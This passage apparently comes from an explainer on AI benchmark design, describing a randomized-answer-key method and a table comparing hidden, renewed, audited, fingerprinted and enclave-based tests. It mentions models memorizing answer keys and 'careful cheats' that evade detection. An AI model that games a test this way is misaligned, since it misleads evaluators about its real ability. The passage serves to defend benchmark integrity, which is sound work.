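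Doubling the score also doubles its random error. For a model that can solve 70% of the questions, the evaluator needs about four times as many questions to match the precision of an ordinary test. The evaluator also has to choose each answer truly at random. If it tends to pick the more obvious one, models that have not seen the key will tend to pick it too, and some may score above 50%.

This approach lets outsiders check more than any of the hidden tests do, because they can read every question, rerun the test and report faults. It works only for questions that can have several equally good answers. The table compares it with the other designs.

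| Design | Who sees the questions | What outsiders can confirm | Main weakness | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule, hidden questions | The evaluator, and often the developer's computers | The grade follows from the counts | Faulty questions stay hidden | ARC-AGI-3, AILuminate |
| Practice and official sets | Developers see only the practice set | Whether a model does better on practice questions | Practice also helps on the official set | AILuminate |
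| Renewed questions | Everyone, after a month | Whether recent questions are sound | Most of the score comes from public questions | LiveBench |
| Independent auditor | The auditor | The auditor's estimate of the error rate | The auditor may miss faults or be biased | Proposed for private AI tests |
| Published fingerprint | Nobody new until the evaluator opens it | The evaluator has not changed the test | Says nothing about quality | Part of enclave designs |
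| Secure enclave | The evaluator | Which model got which score on which test | The developer can't find mistakes | Trial with Gemini |
| Random answers | Everyone | Whether a strong model has memorized the key | Misses weaker models and careful cheats | Proposed in 2025 |
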